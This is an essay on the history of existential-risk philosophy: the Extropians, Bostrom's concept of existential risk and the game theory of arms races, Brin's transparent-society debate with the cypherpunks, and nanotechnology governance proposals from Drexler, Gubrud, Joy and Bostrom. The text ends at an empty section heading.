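# Singletons, global coordination and surveillance in Oxford existential-risk philosophy

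## From the Extropians to Oxford: people, institutions and basic ideas

Existential-risk philosophy is the study of dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Much of it developed at the University of Oxford around Nick Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute there until it closed in 2024. One long-running political dispute in the field is whether, if rival states or a few reckless individuals could build something that kills everyone, someone must be able to stop them anywhere on Earth. Bostrom has argued since the mid-2000s that some dangers may be avoidable only under a single top-level authority, and in 2019 he argued that humanity might survive certain inventions only with worldwide surveillance. Libertarians, liberals and some of his Oxford colleagues answered that these measures could be as dangerous as the threats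 they were meant to prevent.

Several people in this dispute already knew each other from a 1990s email list, most of whose members wanted far less government.

### The Extropians

The Extropians were a mainly Californian branch of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and death. Max More, an Oxford graduate who had moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate in philosophy, and his friend T.O. Morrow published the first issue of the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. They meant the title as the opposite of "entropy". They printed 50 copies of the issue, according to *The Extropian Creed*, an essay on the movement. An email list followed in 1991 and the Extropy Institute in 1992.

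The extropian movement was small, but the people on its mailing list wrote a great deal. In *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the British newspaper *The Observer*, McClellan (1995) counted about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people following the list. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a post introducing a browsable archive, puts the traffic at 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, on subjects from cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) to artificial intelligence. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom (2005) conceded that the quality varied, but thought the best exchanges were in some respects far ahead of anything in print on what future technologies might do.

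More set out the Extropians' politics in a kind of manifesto, *The Extropian Principles*. The fifth principle of version 2.6, which he posted to the list for newcomers, is "spontaneous order", meaning order that arises from many people's separate decisions without anyone planning it (More 1996). Part of the case for it comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no group of experts can understand a whole economy, while market prices carry more information than any person or organisation could collect. Extropians also had a more personal reason to favour it, since they wanted to experiment on their own bodies and brains, and an agency that decides which treatments are safe enough could prevent that. More rejected coercion even for the "good of the whole", because he thought compulsion cuts the link between people's choices and the consequences, so that they stop learning from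 their choices. He did allow that planned orders "have their place", and he favoured caution with powerful technologies as long as it did not stifle them.

The Extropians knew that markets can fail, and their answer was more private property. More told McClellan that people pollute the air and the oceans because nobody owns them and so nobody charges for the damage. If they were privately owned, he argued, the owners would charge. This is a real answer to a shared problem, but it assumes that somebody can enforce the owners' property rights.

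Privacy got similar treatment. Hal Finney, a programmer and one of the list's early members, took up the growth of computer databases in the magazine's tenth issue. The usual proposal was a law against using information for any purpose other than the one for which its holder had collected it. Finney, in *Protecting Privacy with Electronic Cash*, objected that governments enforce such laws badly, tend to exempt themselves, and would have to restrict what private people do with what they know. He preferred the cryptographer David Chaum's designs:

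- Public-key encryption lets anyone lock a message that only the recipient can open.
- Forwarding services called mixes strip the sender's address from the message, and a chain of them hides who is writing to whom as long as one link stays honest.
- Electronic banknotes carry a bank's digital signature, but the customer alters the serial number on withdrawal in a way that keeps the signature valid, so the bank can refuse a note that someone has already spent without learning who withdrew it.

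People would then have privacy because they held the keys, whether or not the government approved. Such a system would also defeat the kind of monitoring Bostrom discussed in 2019, and Finney would presumably have seen that as an advantage.

The best figures on how widely members shared these politics are late, from a poll of list participants in February and March 2002 cited in Hughes (2002), *The Politics of Transhumanism*. In it, 56% called themselves libertarian or anarchist, and another 15% chose other, mostly small-state, positions. More than 80% were male and over half were under 30. Hughes also reports that Extropians occasionally discussed technological catastrophe but generally dismissed it as easy to fix or as acceptable given the rewards. Hughes was a sociologist who wanted a social-democratic transhumanism, and so a rival as well as an observer, which may have coloured this report.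 But the manifesto gives it some support, since it attacks environmentalists for "irresponsible doomsday predictions". The same milieu nonetheless produced much of the early thinking about self-inflicted extinction.

Not everyone on the list accepted this combination of ideas. Ben Goertzel, in the 1996 thread *Re: The Extropian Principles*, sympathised with most of the philosophy but wrote that he didn't "get the conceptual connection" between libertarianism and futuristic technology. In 2000, More himself replaced "spontaneous order" with "open society", a milder principle that allows for the rule of law.

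Other transhumanists had never been libertarians. The futurist FM-2030, born Fereidoun Esfandiary, had called in the 1970s for world governance through direct electronic democracy. In 1998 Bostrom and the British utilitarian David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association for transhumanists "across the political spectrum". In *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, Hughes (2012) reports from his own data that surveys of the association's members in 2003, 2005 and 2007 found twice as many on the left as libertarians and conservatives combined.

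The association's founding documents also differ in tone. Its declaration warns that a disaster or war involving advanced technology could cause the extinction of intelligent life, and calls for a social order that can carry out responsible decisions. The accompanying FAQ, which Bostrom produced with contributions from many others, recommends extending the rule of law internationally. So by 1999, well before he had a theory of world order, Bostrom had put his name to a recommendation that most Extropians would have disliked.

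### Who's who

Seven people recur in the arguments that followed.

- Nick Bostrom was teaching at Yale around the time he published his first paper on extinction risks, and moved to Oxford soon afterwards. Most of the proposals in dispute are his.
- Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University in Virginia, was one of the list's leading thinkers and promoted betting markets as a way of settling factual questions. He became a persistent critic of world government.
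- Eric Drexler, an engineer, published *Engines of Creation* in 1986, the first book-length account of molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom). He co-founded the Foresight Institute the same year to prepare the world for it.
- David Brin, a physicist and science-fiction writer, argued that citizens should be able to watch the powerful as fully as the powerful watch them.
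- Anders Sandberg founded a Swedish transhumanist group as a student and later worked with Bostrom at Oxford. In 1994 he observed that transhumanism has no fixed political home and that people attach it to whatever views they already hold.
- Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, came to the subject from the ethics of charitable giving, and wrote *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk.
- William MacAskill, also an Oxford philosopher, helped to found the effective altruism movement with Ord. He has written at length on the danger that one set of values or rulers could become permanent.

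In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson invited comments from 34 people, including Bostrom, Brin, Drexler, Sandberg, Finney and More, for a debate on the list in September 1998. The "singularity" is the novelist Vernor Vinge's name for the point at which machines outstrip human intelligence.

### Existential risk

The central concept, existential risk, dates from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts risks by how many people they affect (one person, a locality, the whole world) and by whether the victims can recover. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

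Under the second half of that definition, some political outcomes count as existential catastrophes. Bostrom wrote that ten years of rule by a regime like the Nazis' would be horrible but "endurable" in his sense, because humanity could eventually recover. If the same regime were permanent, it would be an existential catastrophe even if humanity survived. His list of possible disasters therefore includes two kinds of world tyranny. In one, a religious or ecological movement takes over the world, uses surveillance or mind control to protect itself from revolt, and permanently stops technological progress. In the other, technology advances, but an intolerant world government, perhaps set up by the few people who control the first superintelligent machine, allows only a small part of the good that the future could have held.

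Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the chance of existential disaster below 25%. He offered this as a subjective judgement, without a calculation. The paper's structural claims are stronger and don't depend on this estimate. Societies usually learn to manage a danger by suffering from it a few times, which is impossible with extinction. Safety from extinction is also what economists call a public good. A country that gives up a dangerous technology bears the whole burden while everyone on Earth shares the benefit, so each country has reason to do less than it should. Bostrom concluded that existential risks may call for international action, and that "respect for national sovereignty is not a legitimate excuse" for failing to act against a major one.

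### Why promises fail in an arms race

In this debate, a coordination problem is a situation in which parties who each act in their own interest all end up worse off than they would under an enforceable agreement. Game theorists usually use "coordination game" for easier cases, such as agreeing which side of the road to drive on. Bostrom's 2002 example was a nanotechnology arms race in which each rival would do better to build more weapons, whatever the other did.

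For example, suppose two states, A and B, must each decide whether to build a new weapon, and each scores the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). In each cell, A's score comes first.

| | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by building. If B builds, A gets 1 by restraining and 2 by building. Either way, A gets one point more by building, and the same is true for B. So both build and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had restrained. This situation is known in game theory as the prisoner's dilemma.

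If the two states sign a treaty promising restraint, their payoffs stay the same. Each still gains a point by cheating if the other keeps its word, and still loses a point by keeping its word if the other cheats. Both know this, so neither has reason to trust the other, even if both signed in good faith.

An enforcer works by changing the payoffs. Suppose a third party takes 2 points from any state that builds. If its rival shows restraint, a state now scores 2 by building and 3 by restraint. If its rival builds, it scores 0 by building and 1 by restraint. Restraint is better in both cases, so both states choose it and score 3, and the enforcer never has to punish anyone. Any penalty above 1 point would have the same effect.

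That assumes the enforcer always notices. If it catches only some violations, the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught has to exceed 1. A 2-point penalty then works only if the enforcer catches more than half of all violations, and a 4-point penalty only if it catches more than a quarter. Harsh punishment can therefore partly replace close monitoring for ordinary offences, but not where one violation is fatal to everyone. Bostrom made this point about bans on technology, arguing that leaky regulation may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but that with self-replicating machines that destroy the biosphere "even a single breach could be terminal". An enforcer would have to find the builder before the weapon worked, so enforcing a treaty against such weapons would require surveillance.

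There are two good reasons to doubt that arms races always need an enforcer. The first is that rivals may face the same choice repeatedly. More recommended game theory in his manifesto because it reveals the benefits of cooperation, and in repeated games it often does. Suppose A and B each hold back only until the other cheats, and cheating gains a player one extra point today but loses them one point in every later round. Cheating then brings no net gain on average as long as there is always at least an even chance of another round. Many real agreements survive this way with no authority above the parties. But if a weapon can win or end the contest at once, there are no later rounds in which to retaliate.

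The other doubt is whether having the weapon alone is a state's best outcome, as the 4 in the table implies. If the weapon also endangers its owner, the true figure might be 2.5, and then a state that expects its rival to hold back would rather hold back too. Fear could still push both into building, but in this case inspectors who reassured each side might be enough, even with no power to punish. How much authority the world needs therefore depends a good deal on what governments believe about the technology, and those beliefs can change.

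The number of states also matters. Each of the nearly 200 can hold out for concessions before joining a treaty, and Bostrom thought this bargaining could make it impossible to satisfy them all, even when a universal treaty would leave every state better off.

### Who would do the enforcing

Three arrangements come up repeatedly in the literature, and critics of one sometimes aim at another.

A world government is a single institution with the authority to make laws for the whole planet and the power to enforce them. States might survive, like provinces within a country, but they would lose the final say, including the right to leave.

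Global governance is the much looser system of treaties, agencies and shared rules through which states handle common problems while staying sovereign. It already exists in bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites under agreements that governments have signed. Its weakness, listed in the table, is that a determined state can leave. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

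Hegemony is the dominance of one state, or a tight alliance, strong enough to impose rules on other, formally independent states. It can supply the missing penalty without a world constitution or a vote. The hegemon also decides which rules to enforce, and no one can penalise it.

In 2002, Bostrom hoped that security policy would gradually move from national strength towards an integrated international system. Failing that, he wanted a powerful nation or a coalition to be ready, as a last resort, to use force against a country that pressed ahead with a technology likely to destroy everyone, and he suggested compensating its people afterwards. He did not propose a world government, but the first idea is an ambitious form of global governance and the second is close to hegemony. He only later gave a central place to the "singleton", his name for any world order with a single decision-maker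 at the top.

All of this should have alarmed an Extropian, for reasons found in the 2002 paper. An authority strong enough to stop every arms race is also strong enough to become a permanent tyranny, which is on Bostrom's list of existential disasters, and the surveillance that would let it catch violators would also help it survive revolts. Bostrom thought humanity was much less likely to survive but stagnate permanently than to go extinct suddenly, but he gave a substantial probability to futures in which a flawed or repressive power takes control of an advanced civilisation. A reader who accepted his whole list therefore had to count the permanent loss of liberty among the catastrophes to avoid, and could not give liberty up for the sake of survival. Bostrom and his critics then had to ask whether people who fear concentrated power can accept it as protection against extinction.

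## David Brin's transparent society and the argument over mutual surveillance

In the 1990s David Brin argued that a society could live with cameras everywhere and stay free, as long as everyone could use them, not only the authorities. He called this "reciprocal transparency" and made the case in the December 1996 issue of *Wired* and at length in his 1998 book *The Transparent Society*. He also defended it on the Extropians list, where several people had spent years working on ways to hide from governments and disliked the idea. If Brin was right, people could have much of the monitoring that protects them from one another without giving a single authority control of it.

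### Two cities

In *The Challenge of an Open Society*, the book's opening chapter, Brin describes two cities ten or twenty years in the future. Both have cameras on every lamp post and almost no street crime. In one, the pictures go to police headquarters, where officers scan for offences and perhaps for unapproved opinions. In the other, anyone can view any camera on a wristwatch television. A woman out for a walk checks the next corner before she turns it. An officer arresting a teenage shoplifter follows procedure closely because she knows strangers are watching. The second city bans cameras from some indoor places, but citizens can look into police headquarters, including the room where the police run the cameras.

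Brin thought these were the only two cities on offer, because the cameras were coming whatever the law said. Britain already had more than 300,000 of them, and the price of a camera disguised as a household object had fallen from $2,500 to $399 by the end of 1997. (He also repeated a claim that crime near the cameras in the English town of King's Lynn fell to one seventieth of its former level. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the cameras' effect from everything else that changed, but his forecast doesn't depend on it.)

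Brin liked the novelist Robert Heinlein's remark that privacy laws only make the bugs smaller. He expected the rich, the police and people with technical skill to keep their access to surveillance whether or not it was legal, so a ban would mostly stop ordinary people from using it.

Brin then argued that free societies depend on accountability more than on privacy. Criticism is the only remedy people have found for their own mistakes, and leaders hate to hear it, so the public has to be able to see what leaders do. On this view, privacy is a benefit of freedom rather than its cause. Brin said he valued his own privacy and hoped to keep some of it, but would keep accountability if he had to choose.

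Brin also thought openness could protect privacy, and gave the example of a restaurant. Diners rarely stare at each other, partly because they would be caught. If a regulator put paper screens between the tables, a snoop could poke a hole in the paper and watch without risking embarrassment. This explains behavior in restaurants well, where everyone can see everyone and nobody has much power over anybody else. It works less well for a camera network, since a person on the street can't tell who is looking. Brin saw this problem and wondered whether people would need software to warn them that someone was searching for their face.

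Robin Hanson supplied an economist's argument for the book. He told Brin that many social failures happen because one side knows something the other doesn't. His example was war, which can start when one side misjudges the other's strength or determination. Openness could calm an arms race driven by fear, but not one in which each state gains by arming regardless of what its rival does.

### The cypherpunk answer

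The cypherpunks were a loose group of programmers and activists who wanted to protect individuals from the state with strong encryption and anonymity. Hal Finney was one of them. The essay *Crypto Anarchy and Virtual Communities* gives the boldest version of their hopes, in which people would use unbreakable encryption, untraceable email and lasting pseudonyms to make whatever economic arrangements they liked, and national borders would stop mattering.

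They had a technical reason to think that hiding would get easier. In *The end of privacy?*, a post to the Extropians list, Clark (1998) argued that letting his computer take twice as long to encrypt a message would make an attacker's job millions of times harder. Each binary digit added to a secret key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try but adds little to the user's work, so better computers help the person hiding more than the person searching. Brin replied that nobody needs to break the code if a camera the size of a wasp can film the keyboard from the ceiling. Hanson expected both technologies to spread, giving people much more privacy online and much less in the physical world.

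The dispute on the list began when Finney complained that Brin was seriously proposing "that privacy is evil". In *Brin on Privacy* (9 December 1996), Hanson defended Brin's main point, that a great loss of privacy was coming. He then asked why Brin treated the cameras as inevitable but public access to them as a matter of choice.

Brin replied the same afternoon that he couldn't follow the question. He accused Finney of caricature and said that, since armour was futile, he was asking for a light saber. He also issued a challenge to name one case in history where giving masks to the poor had made them freer. Hanson then reversed his question. If people could never watch the government but could still decide whether it watched them, he argued, they should obviously choose privacy. Brin answered on 10 December that no government had ever known as much about its people as the American one did,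 and no mass citizenry had ever been as free. He added that freedom had risen almost in step with the public's ability to see what officials were doing.

Hanson rightly objected that these correlations, even if real, don't show which choices are still available. Brin's claim that the public can win access to the cameras is a political forecast, and it needed an argument as much as his claim that cameras would spread. Hanson also disputed Brin's claim that encryption would be useless under a government nobody could watch. Brin's reason was that armed men can always break down the door. Hanson replied that breaking down doors costs money, and that a regime that has to pay more to repress each person will probably repress fewer people.

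Finney answered the challenge on 12 December. He defined privacy as control over information about oneself, which made it a part of freedom. His everyday example was a person who leaves a small town, where everyone knows everyone's business, for the anonymity of a big city. He cited letters from Burmese resistance fighters who credited encryption with saving lives, and he pointed to Nazi Germany, where officials first identified Jews and then murdered them. His large-scale example of privacy producing freedom was the American Revolution, which he traced to colonists who had got used to being left alone.

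Brin dismissed most of this the next day as vague. He thought the Revolution supported his side, since its purpose was to make rulers answerable, and he cited ancient Athens, Iceland and Scandinavia as free societies with little personal secrecy. But he said he would join the cypherpunks if tyranny came. Finney admitted that no past case isolates the effect of privacy from other changes at the time, and the same is true of Brin's examples, so the history on either side settles little. The German case, however, counts against Brin's claim that what a government knows about its people has no bearing on their freedom. A free country can keep detailed records safely for decades, but a worse government that takes over will inherit them.

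They also disagreed about whom to fear. Brin listed five dangerous centres of power: government, wealthy oligarchies, criminals, religions and the technical elite. He complained that Finney discussed only government, and argued that encryption would help the other four conspire too. Hanson (1997), in *Transparent Society*, called this the weakest part of the draft book, because history gives much stronger reasons to worry about governments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, thought the two sides were compatible. He wanted complete privacy for citizens and almost none for officials, whom he would film 24 hours a day, and he would make the tapes public.

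The programmer Wei Dai raised a more practical worry in November 1997, asking why whoever paid for the cameras would share the pictures. He suggested that the rich would keep buying privacy with country houses and bug-proof offices. He concluded that campaigning for a transparent society would make one-way surveillance much more likely and barely change the small chance of achieving mutual surveillance. Damien Sullivan, who had read Brin's manuscript, answered that cheap cameras were already on sale to everyone, that the United States had a Freedom of Information Act, and that voters in a democracy could demand the footage. His reply is fair for the United States in 1997, but Dai's prediction looks better for countries without such laws.

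Even if everyone had equal access to the cameras, the resulting society might be unpleasant. Jones (1998), in *"Transparent" Monoculture*, compared Brin's plan to the mutual watchfulness of monasteries and Puritan villages, which works among people who share a morality but causes serious trouble among those who don't. By August 1998 Finney saw the appeal of laws that bound everyone, including the people who passed them, but he feared a dictatorship of the majority in which laws that people routinely ignored would suddenly become enforceable.

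Brin argued that if everyone could see everything, everyone would turn out to be guilty of something, and the public would have to reform bad laws. Christine Peterson, the Foresight Institute's executive director, reviewed his book for Reason in *Nowhere to Hide?*. She found the case for openness convincing but the treatment of encryption less so. She thought Brin's answer to bad laws made sense only in the long run. Police and prosecutors enforce laws unevenly, so she wanted the reform to come first. She had recently told a law-abiding friend that his walking stick, which had a small sword inside, made him a felon in California.

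### Schneier's objection

Grossman (2008) recalled in *The Register* that many people had laughed at Brin's book and reviled it, but that ten years later it was still in print and cited by legal scholars. In March 2008, the security expert Bruce Schneier had attacked its central idea in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"* (Schneier 2008), arguing that an equal exchange of information is fair only between people of equal power. A police officer who learns a driver's name can search databases, open a record or put the driver on a watch list, but a driver who learns the officer's name can do nothing comparable.

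Schneier suggested thinking of a person's existing power as an exponent applied to new information. He gave no numbers, but invented ones can illustrate the idea. Suppose the driver's exponent is 1 and the officer's is 2. Ten units of information are then worth 10 to the driver and 10², or 100, to the officer. If both get twenty units, the values are 20 and 400, and the gap between them grows from 90 to 380. Nobody can measure power this way, but the arithmetic shows how equal access can leave the weaker party relatively worse off.

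He concluded that forcing openness on governments is generally good and forcing it on ordinary people is generally bad, which is close to what Yudkowsky had proposed in 1996.

Brin replied in *In Defense of a Transparent Society* that if power multiplies the value of information, it also multiplies the value of secrets, so widespread secrecy would benefit the powerful even more. He also doubted that transparency could be imposed only on the powerful, because they would define who counts as powerful and then exploit the exceptions. He added that weak people can increase their collective power by joining campaign groups or organising quickly online, while regulators, lawyers, unions and companies keep each other in check.

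The best part of Brin's reply is that people can combine into groups, but this works slowly. A campaign group may change how a police force behaves over several years, but it can't help a driver whom the police have just stopped. Brin's point about definitions is also weaker than he suggested, because democracies already have open-records laws that apply to public bodies and not to private citizens, and he had praised those laws himself.

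### Recording the police

The word "sousveillance", associated with the engineer Steve Mann, means watching from below, as when citizens record officials. Brin (2016), in *transparency battle is far from over*, used the word to describe the core of his position. He wrote that it may be hopeless to stop the powerful from watching, but that citizens can limit what the powerful do with their knowledge by filming them. He thought phone cameras had strengthened citizens without reducing the state's ability to watch.

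One of Schneier's own examples is a good test. In 2005 police arrested seventeen-year-old Erik Crespo over a shooting in a New York lift. A surveillance camera had filmed him doing it. Crespo said that the detective who questioned him, Christopher Perino, had tried to talk him out of getting a lawyer. Perino denied under oath that he had questioned Crespo at all, but Crespo had secretly recorded the session on an MP3 player. After his lawyers produced the recording, prosecutors offered Crespo seven years instead of fifteen, and Perino was charged with perjury.

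This looks like Brin's second city on a small scale, since one recording caught the gunman and another exposed the detective. The two sides weren't equally equipped, though. The building's camera ran all the time, while Crespo's evidence existed because he happened to have the player with him and thought to use it. He also had to hide it, so he needed some secrecy to hold the detective to account, which supports the cypherpunks' argument. And because Perino didn't know about the recorder, it couldn't improve his behaviour in the room. It helped only afterwards, and only because a defence lawyer presented it and a prosecutor was willing to charge a policeman.

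Brin was more confident than this. He wrote in 2008 that when police arrested people for recording them, judges threw out the arrests "every time", but he gave no figures. Even if he was right, those people had still been arrested, and the threat of arrest may be enough to stop others from recording.

### People who don't fear exposure

Mutual surveillance works by deterrence. An officer arresting a shoplifter behaves well because she would suffer if she were caught behaving badly, and the same is true of a would-be snoop in a restaurant. The threat of being caught deters most people, including most criminals and corrupt officials.

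On 1 July 1998, in a thread about the end of privacy, Anders Sandberg replied to another member who had said people would simply have to live with the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Sandberg argued that rational evildoers avoid acts that would kill them or bring an enraged humanity after them, but that "crazies" don't. If a technology ever let someone destroy the world from home, there would be some chance every year that one of them would get hold of it and use it, and over enough years disaster would become very likely. He didn't assume that this would happen, since good defences might be found.

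When the other member replied that such people are rare, Sandberg offered a rough formula in which the damage equals the population, times the share of people willing to use the worst weapons, times the power of the technology they can get. At one attacker per billion, a world of six billion people contains six. The world would easily survive them if each could only blow up a building, but with powerful enough technology, any one of them could kill everyone.

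Sandberg counted Brin's mutual watching among the possible answers, and saw an advantage in that it need not put all the power in the government's hands. But fear of exposure does not deter a person who doesn't care about being caught, so cameras would help only if someone saw the preparations and stepped in before the attack. Sandberg warned that even a fairly dense system of observation might miss a laboratory in a basement. Brin's second city would very likely miss it, because it has no cameras inside homes. Brin had written that he would not trade the privacy of the home for security.

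## Nanotechnology and proposals for a global administrator, 1986 to 2004

A basement laboratory can threaten the whole world only if something made in it can spread or multiply. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) had described a machine that could multiply, which he called an assembler. It was a molecular-scale robot arm that would hold reactive molecules in position so that they bonded exactly where a designer wanted. An assembler is itself an arrangement of atoms, so one with the right instructions could build a second, and the two could then build two more. Nobody had made an assembler, and the security arguments of the next two decades were about what would follow if somebody did.

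By the early 2000s many advocates pictured a factory instead of a swarm of free-floating robots. In *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, Phoenix and Treder (2003) described an appliance the size of a microwave oven. Tiny fabricators fixed inside it would make small blocks, and larger machinery would join these into bigger and bigger blocks until the product was finished. They credited Drexler's later technical book, *Nanosystems*, with the claim that a tabletop factory could copy itself in an hour. In *Ethical Administration of Nanotechnology* (2002), Phoenix estimated that the methanol for another factory would cost less than a dollar. Later factories would therefore cost almost nothing, although developing the first might cost billions of dollars.

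### Drexler's leading force and active shields

Drexler had two main fears. One, which became known as "grey goo", was that a replicator would escape, or somebody would release one, and it would consume the living world before anyone could stop it. The other was the power nanotechnology would give governments. A state with assemblers and advanced artificial intelligence could build an arsenal within days. It would no longer need its people as workers or soldiers, so it would have less reason to keep them content or even alive.

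He considered stopping the technology but didn't think it could work. A country that gave up the research on its own would let another take the lead, most obviously the Soviet Union in 1986. A worldwide ban would need inspectors in every suitable laboratory. It would also create a prisoner's dilemma again, with a much larger reward for cheating, because a government that cheated successfully could end up dominating those that complied.

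Drexler therefore wanted cooperating democracies to be the "leading force", reaching the assembler first and staying ahead long enough to build defences. In the meantime they could let other people use the technology in restricted forms. A limited assembler would make useful products but couldn't copy itself freely. A sealed laboratory about the size of a thumb would let a researcher run experiments by computer in a microscopic chamber. It would let out results but not devices, and would destroy its contents if anyone tried to break in.

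Drexler proposed defences called "active shields", automatic systems that would find and destroy dangerous replicators much as white blood cells destroy bacteria. He thought engineers could design shields that were useless for attack, and that rival powers might develop them together so that neither had to trust the other's work.

The plan is weakest before the shields work, because the builders have to prepare for replicators that nobody has designed yet, while an attacker needs only one gap. The leading force could also take over the world during that time. To prevent this, Drexler relied largely on the force being a group of democracies with critics at home. *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter of the 1991 book he wrote with Christine Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, describes a less reassuring imagined race in which Japan leads, Europe follows and the United States is catching up. Strategists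 in the story play out nanotechnology wars and "come away shaken".

### Gubrud's arms race

Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, doubted that anyone would get a decisive lead. In *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper for a Foresight Institute conference, he argued that the cost of developing assemblers would fall steeply with time. A country might pay an enormous sum to develop them a few years early, but its rivals would soon follow for much less. The leader would have at most a few years to decide whether to impose a world order that suppressed its rivals. He didn't expect democratic politicians to risk attacking a large nuclear power to impose such an order.

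Gubrud expected several powers to have the technology at about the same time, and he thought this would be extremely dangerous because they could build so quickly. He suggested that a mature system might copy itself in about fifteen minutes. If two equal rivals had such systems and one started building an hour late, it would be four doublings behind, with one sixteenth of the other's capacity. Each side would grow until it ran out of material and energy, which Gubrud thought could take a few hours. The late starter would reach its limit an hour after the early one, closing the gap. The early starter would therefore have a strong reason to use its huge advantage at once, before it disappeared. Both sides could work this out beforehand, so both would have a reason to start first.

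He then argued that the danger would remain after both sides had built all they could. Small weapons from each side would fill the oceans and near-Earth space, mixed together at close range. If they were a metre apart and fired projectiles at a kilometre per second, a shot would arrive in a thousandth of a second, while a warning would take ten times as long to cross 3,000 kilometres even at the speed of light. A side that attacked everywhere at once could destroy much of the opposing force before a warning reached most of it. The advantage of striking first would increase as the distance between the weapons shrank.

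Gubrud gave reasons to doubt that nuclear weapons would still deter an attack. Machines could dig deep shelters for a whole population in days, and devices the size of insects could secretly enter another country and disable its missiles. Spying in peacetime doesn't usually start a war, so the victim might not know whether it was under attack. A frightened government could respond by using the new factories to make hundreds of thousands or millions of warheads.

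Much of this depends on the assumed doubling time of fifteen minutes. Gubrud expected early systems to be slower and to need special facilities. If doubling took a month, a delay of an hour would hardly matter, and diplomats would have time to talk. He thought that artificial intelligence could create a slower version of the same problem without assemblers, since a fully automated arms industry is in effect a self-copying factory.

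His remedy began with arms control. He conceded that nobody could reliably check for a few secret nanomachines, but said governments could let inspectors confirm that they weren't preparing to mass-produce weapons. He wanted governments to ban weapons in orbit and agree on who owned the resources of the sea and space before anyone could fight over them. He also wanted nuclear disarmament to continue, even though he had argued that nuclear weapons might be stabilising.

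If a country can go from almost no weapons to the maximum in about a day, an inspection that found none last week gives its neighbours little comfort. Gubrud knew that weak agreements would probably collapse in a crisis, so he concluded that the world would ultimately need an integrated security system, "in effect a single global regime". He did not want a world tyranny, and he thought countries could keep control of their own local laws, but he didn't explain what would stop a regime strong enough to prevent rearmament within hours from becoming a tyranny. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, later cited Gubrud's paper for the first item on his list of problems that a single top-level authority could solve.

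### Guidelines and relinquishment

The Foresight Institute took a much milder approach, based on voluntary guidelines. Its members discussed safety rules during the 1990s and then worked on them at a workshop it sponsored, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle. Under the guidelines, developers should not build anything that could copy itself in the natural environment. For example, a replicator should depend on a fuel or ingredient that doesn't occur in nature, and its instructions should be encrypted so that a copying error would scramble them. The guidelines also suggested that insurers could charge less to companies that complied.

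These were sensible precautions against accidents. A company that wants to stay in business has good reason to follow them, but a government in Gubrud's arms race doesn't, and neither does someone who wants to release a destructive replicator.

In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, went much further in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay for *Wired*. He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than nuclear weapons because they could replicate and because small groups could use them. A nuclear bomb needs rare materials and large plants, while these technologies might need little more than knowledge. He also rejected Drexler's shields, arguing that an automatic defence powerful enough to stop every replicator could malfunction, like an immune system that attacks the body, and destroy the living world.

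Joy proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the search for some kinds of knowledge. He cited the American decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent, but admitted that a ban on technologies with so many commercial uses would be harder to verify. He wanted companies to be open about their work and scientists to adopt a strong ethical code, under which they would refuse to work on banned technologies and report those who did.

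Phoenix argued that this would fail because research was already under way in China, Europe and Japan, and progress in related fields was making the work easier every year. The benefits, from cheap manufacturing to better medicine, were also too great for everyone to refuse. Glenn Reynolds, a law professor at the University of Tennessee, compared banning the technology or restricting it to the military with regulating it more lightly. Phoenix and Treder concluded from his work that some restriction was probably necessary, but that too much would encourage secret development. Joy's precedent is weaker than it looks for the same reason, since the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme.

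### Bostrom's case for preemptive force

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) shared most of Joy's worry but did not accept relinquishment. It recommended more research on existential risks, a framework for international action, and support for safety programmes such as mapping asteroids and developing defences against biological and nanotechnological attack. It also proposed trying to influence the order in which technologies arrive, so that defences come before the dangers they address.

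Bostrom defended his most controversial recommendation, preemptive force as a last resort, with a hypothetical case in which a leading laboratory has just built an assembler and a destructive replicator is much easier to make than a reliable defence. Designs for such replicators may already be on the internet. Most of the research behind the assembler is public, so other laboratories will soon have one. Bostrom thought that terrorists or a lone psychopath would eventually obtain the technology and use it.

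In that situation he wanted temporary limits on what people could do with assemblers, backed by thorough monitoring, until defences were ready. He expected most countries to agree. The coalition would press the others to join and, if persuasion failed, threaten or use force, but no more than necessary. On sovereignty, he argued that a government that went ahead without adequate controls would already be committing a kind of aggression, because it would be putting everyone else in mortal danger. He thought this would be worse than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions. He also wanted democracies to debate the ethics in advance, because they would find it hard to act before the danger was visible, and a demonstration of it might kill everyone.

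If every assumption in the example is true, it is hard to defend one government's right to gamble with everyone's lives. But a coalition would have to judge early, and from incomplete intelligence, whether those assumptions were true of a foreign weapons programme and an untested technology. In 2003 an American-led coalition invaded Iraq over alleged weapons of mass destruction, and inspectors then found no stockpiles. The recommendation also works badly against a country with nuclear weapons, because attacking it could itself cause a global disaster. And if governments know that a lead in nanotechnology may bring a preemptive strike, they have a reason to hide their work, which makes Gubrud's problem worse.

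### An administration for every factory

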